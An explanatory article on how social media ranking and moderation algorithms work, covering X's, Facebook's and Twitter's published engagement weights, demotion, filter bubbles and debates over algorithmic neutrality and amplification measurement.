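# Designer values in content ranking and moderation algorithms, and their effects on what people see and think

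## How does a platform decide what each person sees?

Social media companies use software to choose which posts each user sees, put them in order, and find posts and comments that break the company's rules. Software that scores items and orders them for a given user is a *ranking algorithm*. If it also selects the items, engineers call it a *recommender system*. *Algorithmic curation* means selection and ordering by software instead of by an editor or by time. Every post goes through the same procedure, but people chose the procedure's goals, how much each kind of reaction counts, whose judgements the software learned from, when it hides something, and which settings are the default. *Designer values* are the preferences and priorities of those who build or own a system, as expressed in these choices. Researchers, lawmakers and the companies themselves disagree about how much these values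 change what people see and whether they change what people think.

The most obvious reason platforms select posts is that there are too many to see. Meta says that most people have more posts waiting for them on Facebook than they could browse in one session. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a March 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, cites Instagram's report that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. A post far enough down the list will probably go unseen. Showing posts in time order is also a form of selection, since it favours accounts that post often and posts published just before the user opens the app.

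A company that runs a platform may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back next year, or perhaps some civic benefit. These goals don't help its software choose the next post for one person, because nobody can trace the effect of a single post on whether that person is still using the platform a year later. Companies therefore use *engagement* (recorded user actions such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time) as a stand-in for the goals they cannot measure, because it is available immediately for every post. *Engagement-based ranking* means ordering items by the engagement they are predicted to get from the user.

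In 2010, Facebook ordered posts in its news feed with a hand-written formula called EdgeRank. It combined the user's closeness to the poster, a fixed weight for the type of item (photos above text, for example) and the item's age, so the feed ran roughly newest first. Machine-learned predictions soon replaced the formula, and Twitter, now X, introduced its ranked feed in 2016. X's owner, Elon Musk, said that its ranking had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025, as Social Media Today reported the following January. The choice of what to predict is still changing. Musk said in October that X was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

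### One post's route to the screen

Suppose a local reporter posts a photograph of a flooded underpass on X. Twenty minutes later, a user who has never heard of the reporter opens the app. X (2026) describes what happens next in the notes to the May 2026 version of its published ranking code.

The software first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, along with the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two pools. The first holds recent posts from followed accounts, which cannot include the reporter's. The second holds posts from the whole of X, which a model searches. The model turns the user's history into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and does the same for each post. It then multiplies the user's list by each post's list, number by number, and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates. On large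 platforms generally, this stage produces a few hundred posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The search can be rough because it only has to pick posts, not rank them. But if it misses the reporter's post, that post never gets a score.

X then filters out duplicates, posts past a certain age, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, subscription posts the user cannot open, and anything from an account or with a keyword that the user has blocked or muted. Most of these filters are routine, and several carry out the user's own instructions.

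The photograph of the flooded underpass is still a candidate when the prediction stage begins. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. It outputs fifteen probabilities for each candidate post. These include the chances that this user will like the post, reply, repost it, enlarge the photo, linger over the post or follow its author, and the chances that the user will mark it "not interested", or mute, block or report. The model handles each candidate separately, so the photograph's probabilities do not depend on the other posts in the batch. X says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature, which means that no engineer tells the model that photographs are more valuable than text. If this user tends to stop at photographs, the model has to infer that from the user's history.

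To predict how a user will respond to a post nobody has seen before, a platform looks at how similar users engaged with similar posts, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The platform can judge similarity between users by their contacts or by demographic facts such as language and location, but it relies mostly on behaviour, because it has so much behavioural data. Someone who uses TikTok for an hour a day over four years, skipping half the videos and watching the rest for twenty seconds each, leaves records on more than half a million videos. The platform compares posts by their content at first and, once reactions accumulate, by who reacted. Its predictions about any one person are poor. On most platforms, by the essay's 2023 figures, users engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much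 better in aggregate, and are good at identifying both posts that will appeal to very many people and the small group that will want a niche post.

The fifteen probabilities now have to become one number. X multiplies each by a *weight* and adds the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A photograph with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report then scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. The small chance of a report cancels the value of the likes, and the reply adds twice as much as the like despite being less likely. Real weights differ between platforms and change often, but the calculation is the same.

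Before the feed appears, X adjusts the posts' scores. It lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, since a user who often reacts to one account would otherwise get a screen full of it. Showing a variety of authors also limits the effect of wrong predictions. X also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, including the reporter's. The software then sorts the posts, keeps those with the highest scores, and runs a last check that removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore and reduces the number of branches shown from the same conversation. A separate component adds the advertisements.

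The details differ on other platforms, but the Knight First Amendment Institute found that their systems are far more alike than different. Many platforms also sometimes show a user something unlike their past favourites to learn whether it appeals, a practice called exploration. TikTok particularly emphasizes this.

### Removing, demoting and promoting

Platforms use two systems, ranking and moderation, to decide who sees a post. Moderation on a large platform depends on *classifiers*, which are models that assign each item a score or label, such as the probability that a comment is abusive. The platform acts on items that score above a set *threshold*. For example, a company could remove comments that score above 0.95 and lower the ranking of those above 0.70. A comment that scored 0.80 would then stay up but reach fewer people.

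Removal takes an item away from everyone, while *demotion* shows it lower or to fewer people. Meta says it has used both since 2016 under the slogan "remove, reduce, inform", where "inform" means adding warnings and context. Reducing gives the company the most discretion. Meta's *Taking action* says the company often reduces the distribution of "problematic" content that does not meet the standard for removal, so a post can follow every rule and still reach fewer people. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), the size of the reduction can depend on how often the poster has broken the rules before and on the level of confidence in the assessment.

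A small demotion can have a large effect where posts spread by resharing, because people who miss a post can't pass it on. The Knight First Amendment Institute illustrates this with a simulated network in which a post reaches most users without demotion. Reducing each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% hardly changes its reach, but reducing it by 20% makes the reach fall tenfold, to little more than the poster's immediate contacts. These figures are specific to the simulation, but the mechanism is general.

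Demotion is also hard to detect. A demoted post remains visible to anyone who looks for it, and reach varies so much from post to post that a penalty is hard to tell from normal variation. Users call demotion "shadowbanning" and sometimes suspect it when it hasn't happened. Social Media Today reported that in August 2026 X published the code that affects a post's visibility in its For You feed. X also began testing a tool that shows users the labels that might limit their reach. The test was limited to a random group of accounts at least a year old. X had released part of its ranking code in 2023 but had not kept that release updated.

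Promotion does the opposite, raising an item above where its predicted engagement would have placed it. Twitter's 2023 code, discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. This doesn't multiply their audience by the same amount. A post already at the top of a feed gains nothing from a higher score, while one just below the point where most people stop scrolling may go from almost no readers to many. Researchers therefore measure the outcome separately as *amplification*, the extra distribution a post gets relative to a stated baseline, usually a feed in time order. A post can be amplified without deliberate promotion, just because the model predicts many replies. Space at the top of a screen is limited, so raising one post pushes others down.

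Platforms apply moderation at different stages of ranking. Facebook applies its rules at the start. The first step in Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* gathers posts from friends, groups and followed pages and leaves out those flagged for breaking the rules, so they never get a score. X checks for spam and gore after ranking. A classifier's output can also enter the ranking itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed that platforms increasingly feed judgements such as the likelihood that a post is hate speech into the ranking system, and demote posts on that basis. X's published code likewise puts classifiers for spam and policy violations alongside the ranking model. This makes it difficult to tell whether a post did badly because few people were likely to enjoy it or because the company would rather they did not see it.

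### From followed accounts to recommended strangers

The same scoring system has very different effects depending on which posts it scores. In a *chronological feed*, users see posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The company makes no predictions about users, who control what appears by following and unfollowing accounts. That control weakened a little once Facebook and Twitter let users reshare other people's posts, because users could then see strangers' posts through a friend, and a post could spread from person to person far beyond its author's followers.

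A ranked feed built mainly on followed accounts reorders posts from sources the user chose. Facebook's main feed worked this way for years, and the company still runs one system for posts from friends, groups and followed pages. A second system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, suggests public posts from across Facebook. These suggestions have taken up a growing part of the screen, and Mark Zuckerberg said AI recommendations made up over 20% of the content in Facebook and Instagram feeds (Fortune, 2023). X mixes the two kinds of content further by ranking posts from followed accounts and strangers together.

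TikTok users spend almost all their time in the app on the For You page, where nearly everything is a recommendation and following an account does little to determine what appears. The system seems to rely on likes, comments and playing time, and TikTok's documentation calls watching a video to the end a strong signal. On a feed of followed accounts, people who make videos can build an audience and count on it. On a recommended feed they have to win an audience for each video, and a change in the ranking can cut off a whole type of video overnight. The Knight First Amendment Institute cautions that no platform relies on only one of these approaches, and that the network always matters to some degree. But platforms have moved towards recommendation over two decades, so what a person sees now depends more on the company's software and less on that person's list of contacts.

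### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and affective polarisation

The internet activist Eli Pariser was worried about this shift before TikTok existed. He coined the term *filter bubble* around 2010 and popularised it in a 2011 book of that name. It describes how personalised algorithms can narrow the range of information a person sees. Pariser had asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. One friend's first page of results featured the uprising prominently, while another's had no links to it at all. Two screenshots prove little about search engines, but they illustrate Pariser's concern that people get different results without asking for them and can't tell from the page what is missing.

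An *echo chamber* is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, mainly because of the contacts and sources they choose. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the idea into debates about the internet with the book *Republic.com* (2001), before Facebook existed. Sunstein worried that people who could filter their own news would shut out whatever they disliked, and that like-minded groups talking among themselves tend to drift towards more extreme positions.

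People often use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" as synonyms, but the first can result from a person's own choices, while the second results from an algorithm's selection. A person who follows only one party's politicians on a strictly chronological feed is in an echo chamber. Someone who follows politicians from both parties, but whose ranked feed shows only one party's posts, is in a filter bubble. Changing the ranking would help only the second person. In practice the two causes mix, because ranking models learn from what people click. How common either condition is remains disputed.

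Both ideas come up in arguments about *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Survey researchers commonly measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone who rates their own party at 80 and the opposing party at 25 has a gap of 55 points. This is separate from disagreement over policy, since two people can hold nearly the same views on taxes and detest each other's parties. A feed full of posts mocking the other side could in principle widen the gap without changing anyone's policy views.

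## How can one rule for everybody favour its designer's values?

A rule can treat every post alike and still give some kinds of people far more space than others, so whoever chooses the rule also chooses, knowingly or not, who gets the space. Companies that rank content often call their systems neutral, and their software does put every post through the same procedure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that Google delivers search results "in a neutral way", and Musk wrote in 2022 that Twitter had to be politically neutral to deserve public trust. Phillips-Brown (2023) quotes both remarks in *Algorithmic neutrality* and rejects the idea behind them.

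Suppose a user follows three accounts. A bus company posts twenty times a day and gets about ten likes each time. A comedian posts five times and gets five hundred likes each time. A local historian posts once and gets thirty. The posts are spread evenly over the day, and the user reads only the first five in the feed. On average, the three accounts get these shares of what the user reads:

| Rule | Bus company | Comedian | Historian |
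|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| One post per author | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Most liked first | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The bus company does best when posts appear in time order because it posts most. Limiting the feed to one post per author gives everyone the same share, and the historian gains the most, going from a twenty-sixth of the feed to a third. Ranking by likes gives the comedian every place. None of these rules names an account or makes an exception. A designer who has never heard of the historian still has to decide whether the feed should reward frequent posting, give each author equal space or count likes as votes. A designer who knows how often each account posts can choose the rule that puts a preferred account ahead.

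### Three kinds of bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum made the general argument in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), before social media existed. One of their cases was the flight-booking software that American Airlines and United supplied to travel agents. For every airline, the software ranked journeys on a single airline above journeys that changed airlines. But someone flying to Europe from a small American city usually had to start on a US airline. A foreign airline could offer that passenger only a journey with a change of airline, so its flights tended to appear on later screens. Travel agents made about 90% of their bookings from the first screen.

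Friedman and Nissenbaum used "bias" only for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people or groups in favour of others, and they sorted it by origin. *Preexisting bias* comes from society or from the people who commission and write the software, and it can get in without anyone intending it. *Technical bias* comes from the limits of machines and from trying to turn human affairs into something a computer can process. In their example of a database that matches organ donors with patients, doctors using a small screen may favour the patients who appear on it first. *Emergent bias* appears only once people use the system, because society has changed or the users differ from those the designers had in mind.

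Nissenbaum then applied the argument to search engines with Lucas Introna. In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines systematically exclude certain sites and types of sites in favour of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They wanted public oversight and disclosure of how the ranking worked.

Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine could be neutral, even with those remedies. On this account, a system is neutral only if no values other than its own aim affect its results. A tour guide whose job is to show people the sights, but who takes them to shops that pay a commission, is not guiding neutrally. A search engine's aim is relevance, so a neutral one would rank by relevance alone.

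Relevance has several dimensions. When someone searches for "hurricane", a search engine might have two pages to offer. A long page covers how hurricanes form, the little-known Hurricane Hortense, and forest fires. A short page covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The long page is more informative, but the short one covers a better-known storm and a kind of disaster more similar to a hurricane. The idea of relevance doesn't determine how much weight to give information over familiarity, so the engineers have to base the weighting on something else.

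Phillips-Brown accepts that the searcher's purpose determines which page should rank higher for some searches, but not for all of them, such as a search by a child who is simply curious about hurricanes. A feed has even less information about its user's purpose than a search engine does, because the user hasn't typed a query. Some philosophers also dispute the premise that two such pages cannot be compared overall.

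### Where a value gets in

Imagine a neighbourhood app that ranks local news. Somebody has to make at least seven choices:

- The goal could be more subscriptions or a better turnout at council meetings.
- The measurable stand-in for that goal might be reading time. If older people read more slowly, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, this will overstate how satisfied they are.
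- Training labels come from people. A model that predicts whether a story is "informative" learns from examples that somebody marked, and retired journalists would mark them differently from teenagers.
- The weights could count a reply for much more than a like, which would help stories that start arguments.
- The threshold for hiding comments can be high or low. A low one catches more abuse but also hides more harmless comments.
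- Defaults decide for almost everybody. According to Stray and colleagues, no more than a few per cent of users ever touch most of the controls that recommender systems offer.
- Exceptions take an account or topic out of the general rule. The owner might exempt the council's announcements, or the owner's own posts.

Only an exception has to name anyone. The other six choices can apply to all users alike and still favour some of them.

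Product teams usually choose the measures. Stray and colleagues, who include staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, think this gives the teams considerable influence over what a recommender does. They describe how a team might make a news feed more politically diverse. The team writes a question for human raters, such as whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. It trains a model on their answers, adds the model's predictions to the ranking and tests the result on a small group of users. If diversity rises but engagement falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. If the company keeps the change, the team may limit how far later changes can reduce diversity. The company's choice of which measures to protect this way therefore also reflects its priorities.

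### Intended, inherited or produced by use

A feed may be skewed because its designers intended it, because the model inherited the skew from its training data, or because the skew developed as people used the platform. The skew alone is not enough to show whether anyone intended it, and each explanation calls for different evidence.

The best evidence of intention is internal: messages about what a change was for, test results that managers saw before they approved it, or code that names particular accounts. Outside researchers can look for cases where the company's interest conflicts with the system's stated aim. Phillips-Brown describes the case of Foundem, a British price-comparison site. Google changed its algorithm on 26 June 2006, and Foundem fell from the top three results to the 70s. It stayed near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, so it's unlikely that the site had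 simply got worse. But this doesn't show what Google intended, since a general rule against sites of that type could have done the same damage. Foundem's founders became the first complainants in a case that ended with the European Union fining Google €2.42 billion for unfairly favouring its own shopping service.

To test whether a model's skew comes from its labels, engineers can train it twice, changing only which group of people supplied the labels. If the skew changes, the labels are at least part of the cause. Outsiders who can't retrain the model can compare its error rates across groups, but this is weaker evidence because a difference could also come from the threshold or the choice of what to predict.

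If a skew comes from how people use the system, it should start small and grow, and it should be weaker for new accounts than for old ones. Sometimes a skew arises because people adapt to a rule. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) mentions that when Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers began to post more sensational material about crime, which the rule did not cover. To detect this, an investigator would need the rule itself and a record of what publishers posted before and after the change.

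Which of these explanations applies can also change over time. A company may find that its ranking has an accidental skew and leave it alone because revenue is good. The skew is a choice from then on, so the date of the finding becomes part of the evidence.

### The case that ranking mirrors its users

Defenders of ranking reply that the results mostly reflect users' own values. Granka, who then worked at both Stanford and Google, argued this against Introna and Nissenbaum in *The Politics of Search* (2010). A search engine applies one algorithm to every page and query, whereas a newspaper editor decides case by case. Much of what the algorithm uses also comes from the public. Links from other sites and clicks both work roughly like votes. If people click the third result more often than the two above it, the engine may move it up. If they spend little time on the top result, it may lose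 its place.

People also notice bad rankings. In experiments that Granka describes, researchers reversed a page of search results so that the tenth came first. Participants spent longer on the page, clicked more results, chose results further down and were more likely to reword their search. An engine that favoured its owner over its users would therefore risk losing those users, and Granka cites a 2008 finding that more than 60% of searchers used more than one engine. In this view, when a few sites get most of the traffic, it is because of what the web contains and what most people like. Granka complained that critics had proposed remedies without defining bias or identifying specific problems it had caused, apart from extreme cases such as state censorship. *Does Google shape what we know?* similarly argues that search engines only channel attention and that users determine the outcome.

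Research on recommendations gives the argument some support. Automated accounts that blindly follow YouTube's recommendations can end up at extreme material, yet studies of real people's browsing have found that the recommender is not a main reason people watch it. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) offers an explanation based on a simulation. Most people get little out of niche videos and rarely choose them, so the recommender learns to offer fewer.

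The mirror argument must be partly right, because a ranking model that ignored behaviour would have little to go on. But the same users' wishes can produce very different feeds, depending on which evidence of those wishes the designer uses. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people say which values, such as caring or achievement, they wanted more or less of, and then reordered their X feeds to match. They compared the old and new orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. The average across 188 feeds was 0.06, even though both orders ranked the same posts for the same people. X's order relied mainly on what people were likely to react to and the new one on what they said they valued, and a company can't decide which of the two to use from behaviour alone.

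Granka's defence also suits search better than feeds. People who search have asked for something, and Granka notes that search has no "inadvertent audience" like the people who catch a newscast while waiting for a sitcom. Nearly everyone on a feed is in that position. The reversed-results experiment shows that people notice when the worst results come first, but a designer more often chooses between two orders that would both look reasonable. Granka accepted that some disclosure or regulation could be useful where a search engine departs from its usual ranking to promote paying sites.

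### Biased compared with what?

Calling a ranking biased implies a comparison with an unbiased ranking, which nobody has produced. Claims about amplification have the same problem. In *Lecture II*, Lazar (2024) gives the example of a noticeboard outside a village shop, which amplifies everyone who pins a notice to it, compared with having no board. By that standard, a platform amplifies every post it carries, however it ranks them.

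Stray and colleagues examined the definitions of amplification in use and found a problem with each. In many of them, "amplified" means only "shown". Under such a definition, showing any extreme post counts as amplification, because it means leaving out a more moderate one.

Another definition of amplification divides a type of post's share of people's feeds by its share of everything posted. Spammers could then lower their measured amplification by posting more. If 10 of a platform's 1,000 posts advertise a scam and make up 2% of what people see in their feeds, their amplification is 2% divided by 1%, or 2. Suppose the scammers add 90 posts, which raises their share of all posts to about 9% and their share of feeds to 5%. Their amplification drops to about 0.5, although users see more than twice as much of the scam.

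The usual alternative is a chronological baseline. This makes sense for Twitter, which began with a chronological feed, but it makes much less sense for YouTube, Netflix, Spotify or Amazon. Chronological feeds can also let in a lot of spam. Stray and colleagues conclude that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems.

Even on Twitter, comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one doesn't fully isolate the effect of ranking, because the chronological feed depends on whom people follow, and the platform has influenced that for years by ranking posts and suggesting accounts. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich simulated this effect in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). They created 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution, so that none deserved more attention than another, and boosted some of them in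 the ranking. Each time the software showed a user an account, the user had a 5% chance of following it. After 50 rounds, they compared how often the boosted accounts appeared in the ranked feed and in a chronological one.

Lum and Lazovich measured no amplification, however large the boost, because the favoured accounts had collected so many followers that their posts filled the chronological feed too. If the earlier rounds had been fair, the same measurement would have shown a large boost giving those accounts about four times the exposure. In another version, they reduced the boost after the first 50 rounds. By the same measure, the platform then appeared to be suppressing accounts it still favoured. Real people don't follow accounts at random, so the sizes of these effects mean little, but a comparison with the current chronological feed can clearly miss the effects of earlier favouritism.

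Stray, Thorburn and Bengani agree that no neutral baseline exists, so they define *relative algorithmic amplification* as the change in distribution under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. Researchers name the alternative algorithm without claiming that it is fair. In the example of the three accounts, one post per author gives the historian almost nine times the share that newest-first does. Whether or not newest-first is neutral, this difference shows that the designer's choice mattered, because the designer could have chosen the other rule.

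Holding behaviour constant is the difficult part, because a new ranking changes what people click and post. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adapt. Researchers also have to choose how to add up their results. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* quotes a warning from a study of Twitter that comparing whole parties or comparing them member by member "leads to seemingly different conclusions".

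Recent audits do state their baselines. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) had each account browse both the ranked and the chronological feed on X, and compared how often a given type of content appeared in the two. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) gave automated accounts interests such as gaming and food. One of its baselines was the rate at which the accounts saw matching videos before TikTok's feed began to favour those videos.

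Other proposals need no comparison feed. Lazar suggests scoring a post from zero, if it is on nobody's shortlist of candidates, to one, if it is at the top of everybody's. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* counts a topic as amplified if the people who consume it systematically get little value from it. Lum and Lazovich would count how many people see harmful material. To assess complaints that attention is shared unfairly, they would measure how unequally exposure is distributed between groups and separately check that readers are still satisfied. These measures still require somebody to decide what is harmful and how much inequality is too much.

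Showing that a ranking is not neutral does not show that it is wrong. Phillips-Brown calls neutrality a red herring, since a search engine that puts its owner's shop first and one that hides a page to prevent a war are both non-neutral. Many photocopiers will not copy banknotes, so they are not neutral in Phillips-Brown's sense either, but hardly anyone would want them to be.

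## What do known ranking formulas reward?

The few ranking formulas that have become public all weight a comment or reply far more heavily than a like. Facebook's became known through leaked documents, Twitter published its formula in 2023, and X published a new one in 2026. Each is a list of numbers that somebody chose, so it is the closest thing to a written record of what the platform's designers wanted. The numbers are easy to misread, and some widely repeated claims about them are wrong.

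### Facebook's points for "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", because people were talking to each other less on the platform. To measure how meaningful each interaction was, the company gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" 5, and a substantial comment up to 30, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021. A holiday photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post about a school closure with 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 substantial comments could earn up to 220 (20 + 50 + 150).

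Facebook's staff settled on the weights within weeks. They had no time to see how people would adapt, which can take months.

Facebook gave emoji reactions more weight than likes because it reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort, so a post that gets one has probably made a stronger impression. This account comes from a summary by Nieman Lab (2021), a journalism site at Harvard, of the Washington Post's report on documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen had given to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Facebook's reasoning is plausible, but a strong impression can be a bad one, and an angry face earned as many points as a heart. Mark Zuckerberg has acknowledged that people can use reactions to show dislike.

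At least one employee asked whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material and low-quality news. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show how much the weight contributed to that material's reach. Staff responsible for limiting harm raised the matter with managers, who acted some of the time.

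One remedy was to leave the weights alone and demote bad posts afterwards. Facebook's software could halve the score of a post it classified as bad, which is usually enough to push it far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion and still came first after halving, which led one employee to write, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

After about three years, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, Nieman Lab reported. This is better evidence than the 2019 correlation because the company changed the weight and looked at what followed. But without the size of the effects, it's hard to say how much an ordinary feed changed.

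The data scientists also found that people's activity on Facebook stayed the same after the company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, so the old weight had not been needed to keep users active, at least for this reaction. The weight of 5 was based on a guess about what an emoji means, and the guess turned out to be poor. Setting the weight to zero was also a judgement. Readers of a careful report about a massacre may click the angry face because they are angry at the killers, and the new rule ignores their reactions.

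Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, such as posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so that it could reduce that content's distribution. Lever was in effect saying that Facebook corrects such problems as it comes to understand them, and didn't dispute the findings. Facebook did correct this problem, but years after the first warning.

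### Twitter's formula and two invented posts

Twitter published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. The formula wasn't in the code itself, because engineers adjust the weights so often that Twitter stored them elsewhere. Twitter had to publish the weights in a separate file, which it had already changed once by the time Narayanan wrote about it.

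Twitter's formula, like the one X uses now, was a weighted sum of predicted actions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Watching half of a video had a weight of only 0.005. According to the software vendor PostEverywhere, a request to see less of an author, or a block or mute, had a weight of −74, and a report had −369.

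Suppose Twitter has two posts to offer a user. Post A is a photo of somebody's new puppy. Post B says that cyclists should pay road tax. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the weights are Twitter's:

| Action | Weight | Chance for A | Points for A | Chance for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
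| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.5% | 0.375 |
| Total | | | 0.330 | | 1.230 |

The post about cyclists scores almost four times as high as the puppy post, even though the user is four times as likely to like the puppy post. If Twitter had set both reply weights to 1, the same predictions would have put the puppy post ahead, 0.131 to 0.110. The post about cyclists ranks first when both reply weights are above about 1.4, and Twitter's were far higher.

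The negative weights can reverse the order again. If the model estimated a one in 400 chance that this user would report the post about cyclists, and no chance that they would report the puppy, the post about cyclists would lose 0.92 points and rank just below the puppy. Twitter's formula therefore rewarded arguments that people join, as long as very few people were likely to report them.

Narayanan liked the formula's large penalty for negative feedback, because it let people improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they didn't want. He also liked that Twitter apparently didn't factor in whether a user would pause on a post while scrolling. People also slow down to look at a car crash, and Narayanan argued that a feed that learns from pauses will amplify trashy content that nobody would choose to share.

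*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, wrongly equates a reply with 27 retweets. In the list of weights, a reply counted for 13.5, a retweet for 1 and a like for 0.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes but only 13.5 retweets.

Twitter didn't release its trained models or the data behind them, because that would have violated users' privacy. Outsiders could turn probabilities into a score but couldn't get the probabilities for any real post, so the ones in the table are invented. Twitter also withheld the code used to train its classifiers for most kinds of rule-breaking, in case people used it to evade detection. Narayanan thought this was a significant omission, because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone.

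### What X's engineers still decide

X has since replaced this system with its Grok-based one. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the new code within seven days and release monthly updates, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The code appeared on 20 January.

X's claim to have eliminated every hand-engineered feature covers only the model's inputs, such as whether a post has a picture. Engineers still decide what to do with the model's outputs, and that includes most of the choices that decided between the puppy and the cyclists.

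The training data can also carry values into the model. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, an expert argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a worldview into the code. It is enough, in this view, that the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform, because populist and right-wing accounts use emotional content, insults and disinformation to get a disproportionate share of likes, replies and reposts. This is plausible, but the code X released in January could not confirm it, because code without hand-engineered features would look neutral whether or not the model had learned this. Checking requires a trained model or an audit of real feeds. In May, X added a small trained model with two transformer layers that outsiders could run, along with code for inserting advertisements and for classifying posts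 as spam or as breaking particular rules.

People still decide which actions the model predicts. In January it predicted 19 kinds of engagement, but not clicks on links to other websites. A user's likelihood of leaving X to read an article therefore added nothing to the score of the post that linked to it. PPC Land, which pointed out the omission in *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them*, called it indirect censorship. The list of actions doesn't show that anyone meant to suppress links, but the effect was easy to foresee and fit X's interest in keeping people on the app.

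By August the list had grown to about sixty predictions, including whether the user will open a link, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the August code with the help of AI. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") that on 13 August X also published the weights, which the earlier releases had lacked.

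Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on Business Insider's list of the main positive weights. The penalty for a report comes from JOPR. The one for "not interested" comes from a commentator who goes through each release with an AI model, Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Compared with 2023, X had cut the weight of a reply by more than half:

| Action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
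|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (with blocks and mutes) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the August weights for likes, reposts and replies, the puppy post scores 0.17 and the cyclists post scores 0.345. The cyclists post still ranks higher, but its score is about twice the puppy post's instead of nearly four times. X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. This raises the scores to 0.32 and 1.245, almost the same as in 2023, so X rewards a likely reply between mutual followers about as strongly as Twitter did.

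### Why a weight of 20 may not mean much

The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that one particular user will take the action. It doesn't count the reports or likes a post has received, so a report from a stranger in another country takes no fixed amount off the post's score. JOPR explains that this is why people were wrong to conclude, after the August release, that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports could still affect a post in other ways, such as through moderation or the data that X uses to train the model.

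Weights also depend on how common an action is. According to JOPR, X's code gives this as a reason for the size of its weights. Suppose a typical post has a 2% chance of a like and a 0.05% chance that the user copies its link. With weights of 0.5 and 20, each action adds 0.01 to the score, even though the link's weight is 40 times as large. The weight of 20 may partly reflect that X values sharing outside the app, but part of it offsets how rarely people copy links. The same could be true of Facebook's 30 points for a comment, since writing one takes longer than tapping a button.

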